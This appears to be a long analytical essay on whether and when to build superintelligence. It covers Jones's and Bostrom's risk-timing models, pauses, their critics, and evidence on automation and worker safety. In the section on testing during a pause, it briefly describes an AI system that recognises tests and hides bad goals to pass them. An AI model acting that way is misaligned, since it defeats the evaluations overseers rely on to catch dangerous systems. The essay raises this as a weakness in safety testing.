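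The models also don't estimate how dangerous AI is. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones's work takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model, and the planner uses the AI for years at 1% but not at all at 2%. The second model is more useful here because it needs no estimate of the risk and produces a threshold that readers can compare with whatever estimate they believe. The researchers' median of 5% almost equals the break-even risk when γ is 2 and AI only makes people richer, and it is far below the 29% that applies if AI also halves the death rate. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% is above the threshold in both cases.

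The model also assumes the size of the benefits. Jones has since argued, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth will not speed up much until AI can do nearly all the tasks involved in producing something, because the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Harm may come sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one part of a system, such as a bank's software. If so, people would face some of the risk for years before they got most of the benefit.

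Finally, Jones notes that it could be best for the planner to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, the economist Tom Houlden calculates the effect of a six-month pause that cuts a 1% yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause increases welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause achieves the larger cut. More cautious planners gain less from it, presumably because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk helps them little.

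## Nick Bostrom's case that delay also costs lives

If a safe superintelligence could prevent deaths, then waiting for AI to become safer means that some people die who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die at once in an operation, but who probably has only months to live without it. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game nobody has to play. Bostrom finds that comparison misleading because the people who decline to play will die anyway.

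Bostrom's working paper calculates how long humanity should wait before developing advanced AI, counting only the interests of people alive today. The choice is like that of a patient who may do well to postpone a risky operation until a better surgeon is available, but can't postpone it forever. Bostrom's models consider only the length and quality of life, whereas Jones's planner gains income as well as longer lives.

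### Where the 97% comes from

Suppose people have *L*₀ years left on average without superintelligence, and *L*₁ years with a successful one. Launching it kills everyone at once with probability *p*. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *p*)*L*₁, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*)*L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. For *L*₁, he assumes medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

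The figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. The break-even risk would be 33% if a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and 20% if it added ten, which is the gain that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects from rapid progress.

The 97% figure in this model is the risk above which launching immediately is worse than never launching, for someone who cares only about average length of life. Bostrom has said the model is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. Waiting before launching is usually better than either option. At a 90% risk, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 140 years, compared with 40 for never launching. But if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting 15 years gives about 800.

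### How long to wait

In Bostrom's first timing model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 1 in 40 of the people now alive dies each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research improves people's chances by more than the year's deaths reduce them. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and *p** is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Launching at that point gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait.

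The best delay is shorter when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, a society facing a 50% risk should launch immediately, because many people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

Bostrom's assumed death rate is too high, so it overstates the harm of waiting. A toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population each year, less than a third of the 2.5% he assumes. The risk of death rises with age, so most people in a population with an average of 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. With the real death rate, the best delay in the example above would be about 20 years instead of 9.4, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population.

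Bostrom then adds three refinements. If research removes 10% of the risk a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays below. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The second column applies the same assumptions to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption added | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk | Best delay at 80% risk |
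|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice the discounted life expectancy people already have, so they should take longer to make it safe.

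A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. If waiting raises people's chance of reaching that life, making it even better does not change the best launch date much. If future benefits are discounted at 3% a year and research removes 10% of the risk each year, a society facing a risk above 34% should wait even if life after launch would be infinitely good.

The last row reflects that most people value a tenth extra decade of life less than the first. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom takes his estimate of how quickly extra life loses value from health economics studies. Someone with the preferences he assumes would accept the coin toss if winning made their remaining life worth 2.6 times as much. Most people are probably more cautious than that, and studies of ordinary lifespans are a weak guide to how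 anyone would value centuries of extra life.

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, even with the refinements. This conclusion is less secure when safety research is slow. If research removes 1% of the risk a year and the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is zero before the refinements, 29 years with discounting, zero again when life after launch is also twice as good, and 4.4 years after a further refinement. If the risk starts at 80%, the corresponding delays are 14, 76, 27 and 32 years.

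### Priority to the worst off

An average also hides large differences between people. In the first timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, but someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months. People in poverty or constant pain may also prefer an early launch, because they have less to lose.

Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor makes the best date for launching advanced AI earlier. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

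On one view, the young should have priority instead. If a life is complete at about 70, an early launch endangers young people's chance of a full life and offers old people little they lack. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. If people value life that much when they are old and ill, they would presumably value it at least as much with their youth restored.

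### Hurry first, then pause

In the models so far, Bostrom assumes that someone could launch a superintelligence today. He next separates the time it takes to develop one from any pause between having it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could then examine the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use its abilities in their work. They would make the easiest discoveries in the first few weeks or months, and after several years progress would be very slow.

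Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system is ready, and six months of study would halve it. That pause is clearly worthwhile, because it lowers the risk by ten percentage points while, at Bostrom's death rate, just over 1% of people die. If halving the risk again would take ten years, the longer pause is not worthwhile, because another 22% of people would die while the risk fell by only five more points.

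Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. Speeding up development can even be worthwhile if it brings forward the productive stage of safety research. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, a system that would normally take five years to develop is best launched after 1.3 years.

This advice depends on developers being able to stop in the last days of a race, when a rival may be about to deploy. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

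Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If governments impose one too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse a later pause when it is needed. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which on his assumptions would leave everyone now alive to die of old age.

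During the pause, developers would test the system and launch sooner if it passed. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with a 95% risk of causing a catastrophe fails 95% of its tests, so repeated tests soon expose it. This is optimistic, because a system that recognised the tests and concealed bad goals might pass them all, and developers would then launch it early.

### Whether possible people count

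Two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued for putting safety far ahead of speed, because he was counting everyone who might ever live. He estimated that our local supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, so each second's delay in settling it would forgo more than ten trillion lives. Extinction would forgo far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and all of that time would be lost. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

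In Bostrom's first timing model of 2026, by contrast, lowering a small risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five months. The enormous difference comes from which people he counts, and he has not changed his mind about what each view implies. *Astronomical Waste* already observed that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit.

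Elliott's *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* describes why people feel torn between the two views. Failing to create a happy person leaves no existing person worse off, so it looks like a victimless crime. Yet that person's life could have contained everything that makes existing lives worth living, including joy, knowledge and love.

One objection to the person-affecting view starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he writes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would then break even, just as a 97% chance of extinction does. Most people would find this monstrous. The gamble with extinction is arguably worse, since the survivors of the killing could have descendants.

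Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the expected totals are equal. The bargain would also leave people with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two acts differently, but they do not explain why the end of humanity should count for no more than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

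When critics objected that he had ignored future generations, Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible people equally.

He is probably right about governments, but people can care about future generations without giving them equal weight, and even modest concern changes how long they should wait. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

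### What people want, and whether anyone asked them

Most people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to flourish and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they can understand. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000.

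Bostrom replies that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He accepts that a wish for humanity to continue calls for a separate analysis based on extinction risk, and he has put that analysis off. On understanding the world, he notes that most people cannot explain the devices they use now, and that AI might teach them.

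Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom has answered that working out the tradeoffs can help whoever makes the decision, and that the decision will probably come from a process that is less than fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery, which is persuasive partly because a patient can refuse. Superintelligence would affect all 8.3 billion people at once, whether or not they agreed, and Bostrom's own models imply that different people should want it at different times.

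Haggstrom also suspects that the narrow moral assumptions serve as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a policy readers will think he recommends. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he conceded to another critic that people may quote it carelessly.

### Whether the long lives would come

All these results assume that a superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives if it spared humanity. Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because it accounts only for an end to ageing, and a superintelligence could also prevent many infections and accidents.

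Doubts about whether AI would greatly extend lives matter more when future years are discounted. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left people with the 40 years they have now. The break-even risk would still be 77% in the simplest model, but only 7% with a 3% discount rate.

People might also get much longer lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine had a 50% chance of achieving the same result for people now alive, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a much longer wait. He calculates that if doctors were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, people would face no more risk of death during 50 years of safety research than they now face during ten years of waiting. But he thinks progress against ageing has been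 slow so far. He doesn't estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, although a high probability would undermine his case for hurrying.

Bostrom also treats death as the worst outcome in his models. If a small group controlled a superintelligence and used it to oppress everyone else, people might live for centuries and wish they had died sooner. He gives life after a successful launch a positive value in every case, so his figures leave out this possibility.

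### What one more month of delay is worth

In most of Bostrom's models, AI cannot cause a catastrophe before its launch. Gan drops this assumption and separates the danger of running the current AI model, which continues during a pause, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which a pause stops.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The value of pausing for another month is approximately

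*v* = *mA* − *w*

where *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which a month's safety research reduces it, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. The pause lowers the total risk if *v* is positive.

Gan's example covers the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that surpasses top experts at nearly all mental tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the probability of catastrophe over this period at 75% if the company goes at full speed. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so

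*v* = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

A one-month pause would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%, and a twelve-month pause would lower it to 40%. The 40% is an assumption, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of what careful regulation could achieve.

The value of a one-month pause declines as the AI improves and falls below zero 15.9 months into the period. By then the AI is dangerous to keep running, and there is less future danger for new research to reduce. Just before the end, pausing carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month and prevents almost no later danger. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continued, knowledge gained in a late pause would still be useful.

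Gan's example therefore favours an early pause, whereas Bostrom advises a late one. To test Bostrom's reason for waiting, Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and that half of what researchers learn at the start becomes useless for later models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves to about nine months in. But the advantage is small. If the company moves its research computing to safety work during the pause, the risk of catastrophe is 27% if the pause starts then and 30% if it starts at once.

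Gan's test leaves out Bostrom's main concern, the people who die during a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, a month's delay would lead to at most 5.2 million deaths, if a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of them. Lowering the probability of extinction from 75% to 72% saves nearly 250 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. If the initial risk were 5% and Gan's other figures stayed in proportion, a month's pause would still save about 33 million.

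With an initial risk of 5%, a month's delay is worthwhile on the person-affecting view only if safety research removes at least 1.4% of the remaining risk in that time. Gan assumes it removes 8.3%. Below the 1.4% threshold, more people now alive would die because of the delay than the research would save.

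## Dangerous jobs: what automation saves and what it costs

Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on medicine that nobody has invented yet. But machines that take over dangerous work already exist, so researchers can measure how many injuries and deaths these machines prevent.

### Deaths at work

In 2024, 5,070 people in the United States died from injuries at work, or 3.3 for every 100,000 full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives the main causes:

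| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Transport incidents | 1,937 |
| Falls, slips and trips | 844 |
| Contact with objects, machinery, animals or people | 756 |
| Violence, including suicide | 733 |
| Harmful substances or environments | 687 |
| Explosions and fires | 93 |

Heavy truck drivers accounted for 798 of the deaths, nearly one in six. Construction and extraction workers accounted for 1,032, though only 58 of these worked in extraction, which includes mining. Automation would not necessarily prevent every death in the total, which includes 410 drug or alcohol overdoses and 263 suicides. Many of these might have happened elsewhere if the person had not been at work.

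The American count leaves out illness unless an injury brought it on, but worldwide, illness kills far more workers than injuries do. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that work killed about 2.93 million people in 2019. About 330,000 of them died from injuries and 2.6 million from diseases, chiefly circulatory disease, cancer and respiratory disease, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace deaths up 12% worldwide in past two decades*. Daily FT's *Nearly 3 million people die of work-related accidents and diseases* reports that one in three fatal work injuries happens to an agricultural worker.

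Machines can keep people away from dust and fumes, but they can't remove every cause of work-related disease. A later ILO report links more than 840,000 deaths a year to long hours, job insecurity and harassment, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Over 840,000 die annually from work-related psychosocial risks* (2026). Robots could add to that number if they make people fear for their jobs.

### Factory robots

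*Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful American study of robots and injuries. It uses injury records from 2005 to 2011 for about 80,000 workplaces a year, mostly in dangerous industries. The records don't show which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990 and the number of robots those industries later installed nationwide. An area with many car factories, for example, would have high estimated exposure. American conditions might affect both robot adoption and injuries, so the researchers also predicted each area's exposure from robot adoption in nine European countries.

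An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers lowered injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16%. The areas that later got more robots had not already been getting safer in the late 1990s, which is a good reason to think the robots caused the fall. But the effect on injuries that kept people off work was not significant. Most of the fall was in injuries that put people on lighter duties or moved them to another job.

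Deaths may even have risen. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to data from 33 states and found that a 10% increase in exposure to robots lowered the rate of non-fatal injuries by 0.9% but raised the rate of fatal ones by 1.3%. Between 1996 and 2010, that came to about 33,000 fewer non-fatal injuries and 42 more deaths each year. The researchers valued each death at roughly 100 to 200 times as much as a non-fatal injury, so the added deaths offset between 14% and 27% of the benefit.

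Robots can't have killed most of those 42 people directly. A keyword search of official records in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found only 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years. The search may have missed some, but probably not hundreds. Either robots made the remaining human work more dangerous, or something else raised deaths in the states that adopted them.

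Studies elsewhere are more favourable. *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) found that 10% more robots in European manufacturing was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. The benefits appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong worker protections.

VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* attributes more than 70% of the fall in China's workplace deaths between 2013 and 2019 to robots. It estimates that one more robot per 1,000 workers prevents 0.035 deaths per 1,000 people. That implies that every 29 robots save at least one life a year, which is hard to believe. The cities that bought robots may also have been improving safety in other ways.

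The effect of factory robots on workplace deaths is therefore uncertain, partly because few robots are used in the jobs where most deaths occur. In 2016, American manufacturing had about 13 robots per 1,000 workers, while other industries had about 0.2. But production workers accounted for only 238 of the 5,070 workplace deaths in 2024. To save many lives, machines would have to take over driving, construction and farming.

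### Warehouses and mines

Warehouse robots seem to reduce severe injuries but increase minor ones. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries at sites with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made somebody miss work, such as a broken bone. Most of the others were sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries. With changes of that size, total injuries rise unless at least about two-thirds of them were severe to begin with.

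The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks, but the people beside them repeated the same movements faster. Some workers reported that managers expected them to pick items two to three times as fast as people in warehouses without robots, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Amazon could presumably have installed the robots and raised the pace less, so some of these injuries come from how the company used them.

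Simpler comparisons of Amazon's warehouses contradict each other. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by a coalition of unions that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at other sites. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower injury rates in 2022, including for injuries that made workers miss work. The unions may have counted some injuries as serious that Burtch and colleagues would not have. Robotic sites may also differ from other sites in age, size or the goods they handle.

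Mining companies have gone further and taken drivers out of their trucks. By 2022 the world's mines had 1,070 driverless haul trucks, 706 of them in Australia. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only 11% fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers.

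Other figures for the same mine show much larger reductions. Its owner, BHP, says the mine has had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's mines without driverless trucks, the Australasian Mine Safety Journal reports. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) says the mine's overall incident rate fell by more than 90% in the four years around the change. Replacing every truck with one that has 11% fewer incidents could not produce a drop that large. Either the driverless trucks improved a great deal during those years, or the mine also became safer for other reasons.

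Incident rates may understate the benefit, however, because an incident is less dangerous when nobody is in the cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe how lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp. A tyre exploded and damaged the cab, but nobody was inside. Operating machines remotely also protects miners from dust, diesel fumes and vibration, so it could prevent some disease as well as accidents.

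The remaining danger is mostly to people who share the road with the trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 official summaries of incidents with driverless trucks between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver crossed a driverless truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In another case, a driver went through a junction less than ten metres in front of a turning truck, perhaps trusting it to stop. The truck stopped, but in ten other incidents driverless trucks slid on wet roads.

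### The workers whom machines replace

Injury rates cover only people who still have jobs. Gihleb and colleagues found that the same increase in robots that lowered injuries by 16% also raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse in the surrounding area by 10.5%. Reported days of poor mental health rose by 14.9%, though the suicide rate did not change significantly. The researchers blame pressure on jobs and the fear it causes. They cite earlier research finding that robots reduced employment and wages in the most exposed parts of the United States and China.

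Harm of this kind could easily outweigh the lives saved at work. Suppose an area has a million people, half of them in full-time work, and 150 deaths a year from drugs and alcohol. A 10.5% increase would mean about 16 more deaths. At the national rate, about 17 people in the area would die from work injuries each year, so robots would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths to offset the increase.

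Hospital records are more encouraging. Ang and colleagues found fewer hospital stays overall where robots spread, both for injuries and for conditions linked to despair, such as alcohol and drug abuse. But the benefits went mainly to young workers, and those over 45 tended to do worse. A 50-year-old who loses a factory job has less time to learn another trade and often more trouble getting hired.

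In Germany, which has more robots per worker than the United States, Gihleb and colleagues found a 5% fall in disability and no significant effect on mental health. They think this is mainly because robots did not cause disruptive job losses there. Service jobs grew as factory jobs declined, and most of the shift came from young people starting work in services instead of factories. Factory workers who retrained were even less likely than others to become unemployed. The damage to health in American towns may therefore come from how people lost their work and what help they got, both of which governments can change.

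### Driverless cars and California's freeway ban

Road crashes killed 1,146 American workers in 2024, so safer driving could save more workers than safer factories. The best evidence that automation makes driving safer comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it reports a reduction of 95%.

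Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used methods from peer-reviewed papers and published the data for others to check. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. Waymo raises the human figure because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. That adjustment is questionable, but it makes only a modest difference. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74%.

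Newer cars don't explain much of the gap either. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over sober professional drivers would be smaller.

Waymo also acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant fall in deaths alone, that its main cities get hardly any snow, and that the comparison leaves out freeways. Long-distance truck drivers spend much of their time on freeways.

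On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The company then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

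The department could limit its response because a faulty driverless car endangers only the people near it. It banned Waymo's cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide After California Calls Them An ‘Imminent Hazard’* (2026) reports that rules adopted in April let the department impose targeted limits like this one. The department can also lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

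Regulators can also monitor the cars' safety in the meantime, because companies must report crashes to the federal government. They need to consider the crash rate per mile as well as the total. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

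CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem after similar incidents in the spring, when it stopped freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The cars returned to the freeways in the summer and made the same kind of mistake in November. Nobody was hurt in November, and the California DMV imposed a new restriction, but MIRI expects no second chance to correct a mistake with superintelligence.

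Being able to reverse a decision is also a reason to start early. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting until they are much safer. The argument is much weaker for a technology that nobody could withdraw.

### How much extinction risk the saved lives would justify

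Suppose that advanced AI would prevent *D* deaths at work each year but add *r* to the yearly risk of extinction. In a world of *N* people, the added risk costs *rN* expected lives a year. The gain and the loss are equal when

*r* = *D*/*N*

With 8.3 billion people alive, the break-even risk is:

| Deaths prevented each year | Number | Break-even added risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal work injuries in the United States | 5,070 | 0.00006%, or 1 in 1.6 million |
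| All fatal work injuries in the world | 330,000 | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| All work-related deaths in the world | 2.93 million | 0.035%, or 1 in 2,800 |

All three figures favor AI because they are calculated as if it would prevent every death and do no harm to the workers it replaced. They also count every death equally, regardless of how many years the person had left. More than half of the Americans who died at work in 2024 were 45 or older, so they probably had fewer years left than the world average of about 40. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make the acceptable risk smaller.

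The impersonal view also counts the future lives that extinction would prevent. If there were 80 billion of them, the break-even risk for all the world's fatal work injuries would fall further, from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 270,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect rapid AI progress to add more risk than this. It adds eight percentage points to their forecast for 2100, or about 0.11 points a year. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 830 million people, so the additional risk amounts to at least 900,000 expected deaths a year. That is nearly three times the number of people who die in accidents at work, but less than a third of all work-related deaths. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the additional risk would amount to about 9 million expected deaths a year, three times the number of work-related deaths.

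Superintelligence might instead pose its risk only once, at launch, and then prevent deaths for decades. If it prevented every work-related death for 40 years, the break-even risk would be about 1.4%, or 0.16% if it prevented only fatal workplace accidents. Bostrom's 97% is much higher because ending ageing would save far more people than making work safe would.

### Whether narrow systems are enough

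These sums matter only if saving the lives requires accepting the risk, and most of the gains so far did not require it. The factory robots in these studies repeated movements that engineers had programmed. Driverless haul trucks and Waymo's taxis are narrow systems too. Hackers could misuse them and faults could kill people, but systems this limited have no way to take over the world.

General AI should therefore get credit only for the deaths that narrow systems could not prevent. If narrow systems could prevent 80% of the world's fatal work injuries, general AI would save 66,000 lives a year instead of 330,000. The break-even risk would fall from 1 in 25,000 a year to 1 in 126,000.

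General AI could be more useful in jobs where the surroundings keep changing. A production line stays the same, and mine operators can map their roads, but every roof and every small farm is different. Farming and construction are also among the deadliest jobs. Engineers have begun to use general models to train and control robots for less predictable places. Google DeepMind, for example, built its Gemini Robotics models by adapting Gemini, its general-purpose model, to produce movements as well as text. A model needs fewer demonstrations of how to handle a ladder if it has already learned what a ladder is from text and pictures.

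Robots like these would depend partly on frontier AI, so slowing frontier AI could delay their benefits. But a robot that repairs roofs needs roughly the abilities of a roofer, which are far short of superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty exempts narrow systems, but its limits on training could still delay better general models for robots, and some workers might die as a result.

The number of workers who would die depends on how quickly employers would have bought the robots. The Asia-Pacific region has 63% of the world's work-related deaths, and in its poorer countries a farm labourer may cost much less than a machine. Equipment that needs no AI, such as a roll bar on a tractor or a guard rail on a roof, could make many of these workers safer sooner.

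## Science, medicine and software security: benefits and harms from the same abilities

Most of the gains in workplace safety so far have come from narrow systems. Frontier AI has achieved more in mathematics, biology and software security, but it is harder to estimate how many lives those achievements will save. Some are complete, while others are early steps towards treatments that may never work.

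### Finished results in mathematics

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture concerns waves that pile up at a point and implies that extreme focusing cannot last long, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, followed the next day.

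The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how much space a pencil needs to turn until it has pointed in every direction, and how that space depends on the pencil's thickness. Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) introduces the problem with a pencil on a desk. Spinning the pencil about its middle sweeps out a circle. Sliding it cleverly as it turns takes much less area, and an infinitely thin pencil needs none. In three dimensions, the space needed shrinks only very slowly as the pencil gets thinner. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this in 2025, after mathematicians had tried for five decades. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's models extended the result to any number of dimensions.

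Such results can be cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000. Mathematics suits AI because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. A proof is also finished once someone has checked it, whereas a new drug still needs years of trials.

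People may take much longer to understand a proof than to check it. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Mathematicians complain that AI companies flood the field with almost unreadable papers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

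A proof about waves is unlikely to save lives soon, but another result that OpenAI announced in October may have more practical value. Its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain problem. This reopens the question of how fast computers could do some tasks in biology and database management, although it doesn't provide a faster program for any of them.

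### An enzyme system with an unknown purpose

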